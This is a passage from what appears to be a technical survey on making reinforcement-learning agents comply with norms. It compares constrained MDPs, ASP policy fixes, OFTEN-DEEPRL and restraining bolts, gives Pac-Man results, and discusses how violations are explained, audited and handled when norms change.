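The cap applies to the average number of violations, so it can permit a policy that often breaks the law. In the earlier example, the three roads have task values of 9, 8 and 7.29 and expected violation counts of 0.9, 0.5 and 0. With a cap of 0.5, a car that has to follow a fixed policy takes the middle option, which no weighted sum would select. A car that may choose at random does better by taking the short route with probability 5/9 and the long route otherwise. Its average task value is then about 8.24 and its expected violation count is exactly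 0.5. This satisfies the cap, although the car is certain to break the law whenever it takes the short route.

A cap of 0 demands full compliance, which no policy can achieve when a violation is unavoidable. The designer therefore needs some idea of how much compliance is achievable. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also point out that the constraints in these problems are numerical. A norm has to be turned into a cost before the method can use it, and in NGRL the normative supervisor does this.

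### Planning around violations

Norms may change after an agent has finished training, and retraining it takes time. In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) propose repairing the agent's decisions while it is running. In answer-set programming (ASP), a programmer writes down the rules a solution must satisfy, and a solver searches for solutions. When a norm violation arises, the solver produces an emergency plan that avoids further violations within a chosen planning horizon or, if that is impossible, minimizes the penalty for them. Adam and Eiter call this a policy fix, and they aim to change as few of the agent's decisions as possible.

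The guarantee covers only what happens within the planning horizon. For the self-driving car, a two-action plan is long enough to show that "short" leads to a violation. If there were a tunnel before the one-way street, the plan would need to cover three actions. A longer horizon gives the solver more possibilities to consider, and a car in traffic needs an answer quickly.

*OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025), short for "on-the-fly teaching of ethical norms to deep reinforcement learning agents", applies the same idea to neural networks. According to Neufeld and colleagues, it builds policy fixes directly into the agent's policy. If the network then acts without consulting the solver, its behaviour again depends on how well it has learned.

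Both methods need an abstract model of the environment, written in the solver's language. Neufeld and colleagues say that both can express only maintenance obligations, so neither could express a deadline like the merchant's.

### Requiring a minimum probability

Makarova and Abbas let the designer state how likely compliance has to be. Their constraints use a probabilistic temporal logic and have the form

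P≥λ(Φ U Ψ)

This means that with a probability of at least λ (lambda), Ψ eventually becomes true and Φ holds at every step before that. For the car, Φ could be "not on a private road" and Ψ "at the destination", with λ set to 0.99. Makarova and Abbas note that engineers often derive thresholds like λ from the failure rates of a system's components.

Their algorithm needs to know all the transition probabilities. It starts from a policy that satisfies the constraint and goes through the states one at a time:

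1. It calculates the probability of satisfying the constraint from each state under the current policy.
2. In the state under consideration, it keeps only the actions for which this probability is at least λ.
3. It switches to the remaining action with the highest value for the task, if this is an improvement.

The algorithm stops when no change brings an improvement. Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that the resulting policy satisfies the constraint and is locally optimal, meaning that no change in a single state would improve it without breaking the constraint. Changing several states at once might still produce a better policy.

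The published steps do not seem to be enough to guarantee that the constraint holds. Suppose λ is 0.5, and the agent's only first move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise fails. After a success, the agent can either reach its goal with certainty or take an action that earns more but reaches the goal with probability only 0.6. The cautious policy satisfies the constraint, since 0.7 is above 0.5. But in the second state, the algorithm switches to the riskier action, which it allows because 0.6 is also above 0.5. This lowers the probability from the start to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which violates the constraint. Checking the probability from the starting state before each change would fix this.

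Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two small problems, with four and six states, under two constraints each, and compared the results with the best policies found by brute force. The algorithm found the best policy for both constraints in the smaller problem but got stuck at a local optimum for both in the larger one. Letting it choose at random some of the time helped. For a constraint that required the agent to avoid a hazard with a probability of at least 0.85, the algorithm found the global optimum in 42 of 100 runs with the best setting. The method does not yet handle conflicts between norms.

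The table compares these methods with NGRL. It describes what each method provides when its model is correct and its computation exact.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs in advance | Norms it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGRL with the theorem prover | lowest expected non-compliance count | labels and formalized norms | duties that apply at each step, permissions, constitutive norms; contrary-to-duty obligations if it counts violations |
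| Shield that tolerates no risk | no violation in any run, if one can be avoided | a simplified model of the environment | safety rules in temporal logic |
| Constrained MDP | an expected violation count below a cap | a cost for each violation and an achievable cap | any norm that can be turned into a cost |
| Policy fixes | no violations, or the lowest cost, within the planning horizon | an abstract model of the environment | maintenance obligations |
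| Deontically constrained policy improvement | a minimum probability of compliance, if the algorithm also checks the starting state | all transition probabilities | conditions that must hold until a goal is reached |

OFTEN-DEEPRL has the same requirements as policy fixes and covers the same norms.

### A comparison on Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues compared their 2026 agents with policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL. The comparison covers only the "vegan" and "vegetarian" norms, because those are the norms the developers of the other two methods had modelled.

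| Norms | Method | Games won | Average score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Restraining bolts, PPO | 89.23% | 838.69 | 0.005 |
| Vegan | Restraining bolts, DQN | 93.06% | 868.94 | 0.009 |
| Vegan | OFTEN-DEEPRL | 89% | 824.84 | 0.06 |
| Vegan | Policy fixes | 88% | 792.63 | 0.19 |
| Vegetarian | Restraining bolts, PPO | 87.68% | 963.06 | 0.024 |
| Vegetarian | OFTEN-DEEPRL | 88% | 1,139.45 | 0.03 |
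| Vegetarian | Policy fixes | 74% | 899.71 | 0.05 |
| Vegetarian | Restraining bolts, DQN | 89.92% | 1,213.73 | 0.053 |

Under the "vegan" norm against eating ghosts, agents with restraining bolts ate one ghost every 110 to 200 games. Agents trained with OFTEN-DEEPRL ate one about every 17 games, and agents with policy fixes ate one about every five. The methods that plan ahead with a model therefore did not lead to fewer violations than learning from punishments, even though only they use explicit knowledge of how the game works.

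For the vegetarian norms, the order partly reverses. The DQN agents scored highest but broke the norms more often than the OFTEN-DEEPRL agents. The PPO agents had the fewest violations, partly because they avoided many of the blue ghosts they were allowed to eat. OFTEN-DEEPRL scored about 176 points more than PPO with only slightly more violations, so a designer could reasonably prefer it.

The comparison was also made under unequal conditions. Neufeld and colleagues took the figures for the other two methods from the OFTEN-DEEPRL paper rather than rerunning them, and their own agents had trained on more steps of the game. But each training step takes considerably longer with the other methods because of the planning, so comparing only the number of steps would also be misleading. A fairer test would give every method the same computing time, including time spent searching for punishments.

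Tests like these can also provide some assurance. If an agent plays 10,000 games without breaking the norm, one can be 95% confident that it breaks the norm in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 games. This holds however the agent was trained, but only for that agent and for games like those in the test. It would not apply to a different maze, or to the same agent after further training.

### Combining the penalty with a runtime filter

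The runtime filter can guarantee that the agent takes an action that complies with the norms whenever one is available, even if approximate learning has left its Q-values badly wrong. This guarantee covers every step of every run, not just the average over runs. However, the filter uses the same labels and formalized norms as the penalty, so it can't correct errors in either.

The filter cannot predict deadlocks, so the agent still needs the penalty to learn to avoid them. The 2022 Pac-Man results also support using the filter and the penalty together.

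How much the filter adds depends on the norm. It can enforce a ban on eating ghosts by blocking the forbidden move just before it happens, but it may act too late to enforce a deadline. A merchant who has to reach the market by sunset breaks no norm by stopping to collect wood, even if the stop will make it late. By the time the violation is one step away, the merchant may be too far from the market for any action to prevent it. With norms like this, the agent has to rely almost entirely on what it learned from punishments.

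Neufeld's experiments used the filter only after training, but a designer could also leave it on while the agent learns. If the penalty were also kept, the self-driving car would still learn to take the long route, without breaking any norm it could have obeyed at that moment. The Q-learning correction would have to ignore the actions the filter blocks, because their entries would stay at 0 and could make a deadlock look harmless.

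The designer would then have to keep the filter on permanently. An agent that has never tried a forbidden action has not learned to avoid it, so without the filter it might trespass the first time it had the chance.

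## What can be explained and audited

Suppose a self-driving car trained with NGRL drives onto a private road and the owner complains. An investigator might want to know

- which norms the designer gave the car;
- why driving onto the road did or did not bring a penalty in training;
- why the car drove onto the road.

The norms are readable because the designer wrote them as a list of rules. A penalty is also easy to explain, because it comes from a proof. Neufeld and colleagues chose defeasible deontic logic partly because its proofs show how the prover reached each conclusion. The designer does not have to save these proofs during training, because the prover always gives the same result for the same labels, norms and action. An investigator can run it again later, as long as the designer has kept the version of the norms used in training.

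The car's choice is much harder to explain, because the trained car consults only its Q-values.

### What the learned values leave out

According to Neufeld, the only information about the normative system that an agent's Q-values retain is how likely violations are from a given point. For example, the car's compliance value for "short" at the start of its trip is −0.9, and it would be the same if the one-way street led to a pedestrian zone instead of a private road.

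Even the likelihood of a violation is hard to read from a single number. With a discount factor of 0.9, a value of −0.81 can mean either that the agent is certain to break a norm two steps later, since 0.9² = 0.81, or that there is a 90% chance of an unavoidable violation one step later.

Keeping compliance separate from the task does preserve some information. The car has a task value of 9 and a compliance value of −0.9 for "short", compared with 7.29 and 0 for "long". An investigator can tell from these four numbers that the car gave up 1.71 points of task value to avoid a violation. If the designer had instead subtracted a punishment of 5 from the task reward, the car would have only two numbers, 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for "short" and 7.29 for "long". An investigator couldn't tell from those whether "short" violates a norm or is just a slow road.

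The 2025 version of normative restraining bolts preserves more information, because its agents learn separate Q-values for each norm. If the car would go on to enter the private road, "short" would have a value of −0.9 for the ban on trespassing and 0 for the ban on illegal reversing. An investigator could then see which norm the car would break. The 2026 version preserves less information than the original NGRL, because its agents learn from a single combined reward.

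### The objection that reward functions hide faults

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticized using inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and infers a reward function that would account for it, to make AI systems ethical. They argued that ethical judgement goes beyond simple models of behaviour because it involves, for example, norms that extend over time and questions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. They concluded that people and AI systems cannot coordinate or reason morally with each other unless the systems represent norms explicitly.

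Neufeld takes two objections from their paper. The first is that a utility function, which scores actions or outcomes, cannot by itself represent the subtleties of many legal systems. The second is that if the function is faulty, someone who can examine only the agent's policy will find it difficult or impossible to work out what went wrong. Neufeld accepts that the first objection also applies to rewards a designer writes by hand.

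Scheutz and Little argue in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that an agent without explicit norms cannot represent a conflict between norms. It can represent only its choice of action, they say, so it cannot give a genuine explanation of why it acted as it did.

The objection about subtleties is weaker against NGRL, because NGRL does not rely on the reward function to represent the law. The rules represent exceptions, definitions and priorities, and the prover applies them before the agent receives any numerical penalty. The theorem-prover version cannot express deadlines, but the automata in restraining bolts can. An investigator can also use the supervisor to check simple counterfactuals, such as whether an action that the car did not take would have broken a norm.

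The reply is incomplete because turning the prover's verdict into a penalty discards information. Suppose one car turns right at a green light and another turns right at a red light under a rule that permits this when it is safe. Both receive a penalty of 0. A human driver, or someone who ran the prover again, could explain that the second turn relied on an exception, but the learned values don't record this.

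Explicit norms make a fault easier to trace only if the fault is in the norms themselves. If the agent has learned the wrong behaviour from the right penalties, an investigator still has to examine the learned policy.

### Diagnosing a suspected violation

Neufeld describes what an investigation of a trained agent would involve:

1. Someone notices an action that seems to break a norm.
2. An investigator runs the normative supervisor on that action and the state in which the agent took it.
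3. If the prover finds no violation, either the person who noticed the action was mistaken, or the norms or their implementation are too permissive. In the latter case, the designer corrects them and retrains the agent from scratch.
4. If the prover finds a violation, the investigator knows that the agent learned to choose a non-compliant action, but not why.

In the private road example, the owner may be wrong about where the private land begins. The designer may have written a permission for deliveries so broadly that it also covers passenger trips. The car's map may also not mark the road as private, so the prover never receives the label it needs.

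The prover finds no violation in the accident at the power pellet, where a ghost became scared only after Pac-Man had chosen his move. An investigator could find the cause without looking at the Q-values.

If the prover does find a violation, there are many possible causes. Neufeld's procedure ends at this point, but some further checks could narrow them down:

| Possible cause | Check | What remains unknown |
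|---|---|---|
| The agent was in a deadlock | Run the supervisor on every available action | Why the agent entered the deadlock |
| The agent broke one norm to avoid breaking several later | Simulate what follows from each action | Whether the real environment matches the simulation |
| A weighted sum gave compliance too little weight | Compare the separate task and compliance values | Which weight would be large enough |
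| The agent had too little experience of the situation | Count how often it tried each action there in training | How much more training it needs |
| The agent could not distinguish two situations | Change its features and retrain it | Which features to change, if there are many |

Neufeld made such a diagnosis in 2022, finding that a feature that ignored the ghosts' colour kept Pac-Man from using his permission to eat blue ones. The search was manageable because the agent used a short list of features with understandable meanings. A neural network has far more weights, and most have no obvious meaning.

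### What a violation report contains

An investigator can run these checks only if someone has recorded what happened. The runtime filter can keep such records at no extra computational cost, because it runs the prover at every step anyway. Neufeld and colleagues configured it to store a report whenever Pac-Man had no lawful action. As Neufeld describes them, these reports contain

- a formal representation of the environment and the norms at that moment;
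- the available actions;
- the least bad of those actions.

The reports allowed the researchers to reconstruct the deadlocks and confirm that Pac-Man could not have avoided a violation once he was in one.

The filter's logs can also show which events were violations. In one test, a Pac-Man agent that had broken the ban on eating ghosts was then allowed to eat another ghost of the same colour. It ate 68 ghosts in 1,000 games, but the logs recorded only 57 violations because it had permission to eat the other 11. Counting the ghosts alone would have overstated its violations.

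A designer can use a stored report to see how a new norm would have changed the supervisor's recommendation in a recorded situation. In one report, Pac-Man had a scared ghost directly to the east and another around a corner to the northwest. Neufeld and colleagues added a contrary-to-duty obligation, under which Pac-Man must stand still if he eats a ghost. When they reran the supervisor on the same situation, it recommended only standing still, because moving east or west would now break a second norm.

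An NGRL agent that operates without the filter does not produce these reports, because it no longer uses the prover. Neufeld therefore proposes a reporting module that uses the violation count. Whenever the agent chooses an action with a count above zero, the module restarts the supervisor for that state only. The supervisor counts the violations for every available action, and the module can attach the full theory for each one, including the labels and norms. If the car entered the private road from the one-way street, the main part of the report would look like this:

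| Action | Norm broken | Violations | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| enter | ban on using the private road | 1 | yes |
| reverse | ban on reversing in a one-way street | 1 | no |

The module needs little computing time. At the average speed in the Pac-Man tests, checking five actions would take about 5.5 milliseconds, and the module does this only after a violation.

The report shows that the car had no lawful option, but not why it had driven down the street. That decision broke no norm, so "short" has a violation count of 0 and the module does not record the decision. If a designer logged every state and action, an investigator could work backward to the last point where the car could still have avoided the violation. This would identify the decision that led to the violation, but not the reason for that decision.

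The module also cannot detect violations that the penalty missed, because both rely on the same labels and norms. If the agent stores violation counts only for actions it tried during training, it may have no count to trigger a report in an unfamiliar situation, where mistakes are especially likely. The precomputed normative filter avoids this problem because it has an entry for every relevant combination of labels. Neufeld did not include the module in the 2024 experiments and acknowledges that it solves only part of the transparency problem.

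When a restraining bolt's automaton reaches its "violated" state, a log can record which norm the agent broke and at which step. If the merchant misses the deadline for reaching the market, the log will show the violation at sunset, although the real mistake may have been an earlier stop to collect wood.

### When the norms change

Social and ethical norms change over time, and traffic laws differ between countries. Neufeld and colleagues consider this a reason to keep the normative supervisor separate from the agent. When the supervisor runs as a filter, a designer can replace the norms without changing the policy, and the agent follows the new norms from its next action. But if the agent learned the norms in training, the designer has to retrain it from scratch after every change.

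An agent trained on outdated norms can make two kinds of mistake. If the owner of the private road opens it to the public, an NGRL car still has a compliance value of −0.9 for "short", so it keeps taking the long route and loses 1.71 points of task value on every trip. If the authorities instead close a road on the long route, the car's compliance value for "long" is still 0, so it drives onto the closed road.

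Adding a runtime filter would solve only part of this problem. The filter would stop the car from entering the closed road if a lawful alternative existed, but it would not make the car plan a new route. When the private road opened, the filter would let the car use it, but the car would still avoid it because its learned values had not changed.

A filter that uses a precomputed table is also slower to update, because the designer has to rebuild the table under the new norms. Retraining the agent can be far more demanding, especially with neural networks, and a new norm might require a new search for suitable punishments. The 2025 version of restraining bolts can suspend a norm without retraining, but it cannot add a norm for which the agent has learned no values.

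In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens describe a similar problem in AI alignment more broadly. They argue that constraints built directly into a policy during training are often opaque, hard to edit and hard to reuse with another model. They call this "Alignment Waste" and propose learning rewards that people can inspect, edit and reuse separately from the policy. The normative system in NGRL already has these advantages, since a designer can correct one rule and use the same rules to train another agent. But correcting the rules does not correct an agent that is already trained.

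### Agents that keep their norms explicit

In 2025, Scheutz and Little described an agent that keeps a list of obligations and permissions and consults it when it acts. Nobody has to write this list, because the agent builds it by watching others who follow the norms:

- If every demonstrator who visits a state takes the same action there, the agent treats that action as obligatory.
- If demonstrators take different actions in that state, the agent treats each of those actions as permitted.
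- The agent treats all other actions as forbidden unless it has evidence or instructions to the contrary.

The agent then uses Q-learning to choose among the permitted actions. When only one action is obligatory, it takes that action without using learned values.

Scheutz and Little tested the method in a simulated supermarket, where the agent first had to find a shopping basket. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had learned an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 states in which it still had to act. It completed the task almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary Q-learning agent needed about 1,500 episodes to perform well. The researchers report that their agent broke no norms during or after training. A Q-learning agent learning the full shopping task could at first break norms more than 50 times per episode.

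The agent can also learn more general rules by comparing two shopping trips. It looks for places that both shoppers visited and notes what changed from each of these places to the next. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, pick up items, pay and leave. It could then justify its behaviour by saying, for example, "I had to pay before leaving the store".

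Scheutz and Little call such agents explainable "in a strong sense" because they can point to the norms on which they act. This is an advantage over NGRL, whose trained agents have no norms to point to. But the explanation can be wrong if the list of norms is wrong. For example, if all the demonstrators turn left at a certain shelf because it is the quickest way, the agent concludes that turning left is obligatory and would cite a duty that does not exist. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an apparent obligation may simply be the best action for the task. NGRL avoids this confusion by keeping the norms separate from the task.

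The demonstrators in the experiment were Q-learning agents, and those in the basket task had learned to avoid violations because each one incurred a 50-point penalty. The explicit list is therefore partly a readable summary of behaviour that other agents had learned from rewards. An investigator could use the same method on an agent trained with NGRL, extracting a similar list from its behaviour and comparing it with the intended norms. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz explain in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* how norms can be inferred even when the observed agent acts strictly on rewards. The inferred norms would describe the agent's behaviour without being the reason for it.

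Scheutz and Little's method also assumes that the result of every action is certain. If the agent reached by chance a state that no demonstrator had visited, it would have no obligation or permission to follow. An NGRL agent can learn about such states by exploring them, although it may break norms while exploring.

The pipeline in Alcaraz's 2026 dissertation on Pinocchio also combines reinforcement learning with explicit reasoning, which is done by several advisors. They represent stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, who may disagree about whether a norm applies. The advisors use arguments that can defeat one another. For example, an emergency may defeat the ban on speeding, but an ambulance's arrival may defeat the argument from the emergency, so the ban applies again. Someone who examines these arguments can see which considerations decided whether the norm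 applied and which stakeholders they came from.

This gives a fuller explanation of a verdict than a list of violations would. The agent's behaviour is still less transparent than the verdict, because the agent learns how to act through reinforcement learning. An investigator could find out why the advisors objected to speeding but still not know why the agent chose a route that gave it an incentive to speed.

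These studies provide little evidence about whether the explanations help people. Scheutz and Little ran their experiments entirely in simulation and did not ask anyone to judge or use an explanation. Alcaraz qualitatively evaluates the explanations from the algorithm that learns the advisors' arguments, but only in two scenarios, which is too few to show how useful they would be in general. Neufeld and colleagues used their violation reports to understand Pac-Man's mistakes and revise his norms, but they had designed both the norms and the supervisor. A better test would give the same reports to people who had not built the system, such as accident investigators, and measure whether they found the causes of violations more often or more quickly than people without the reports.
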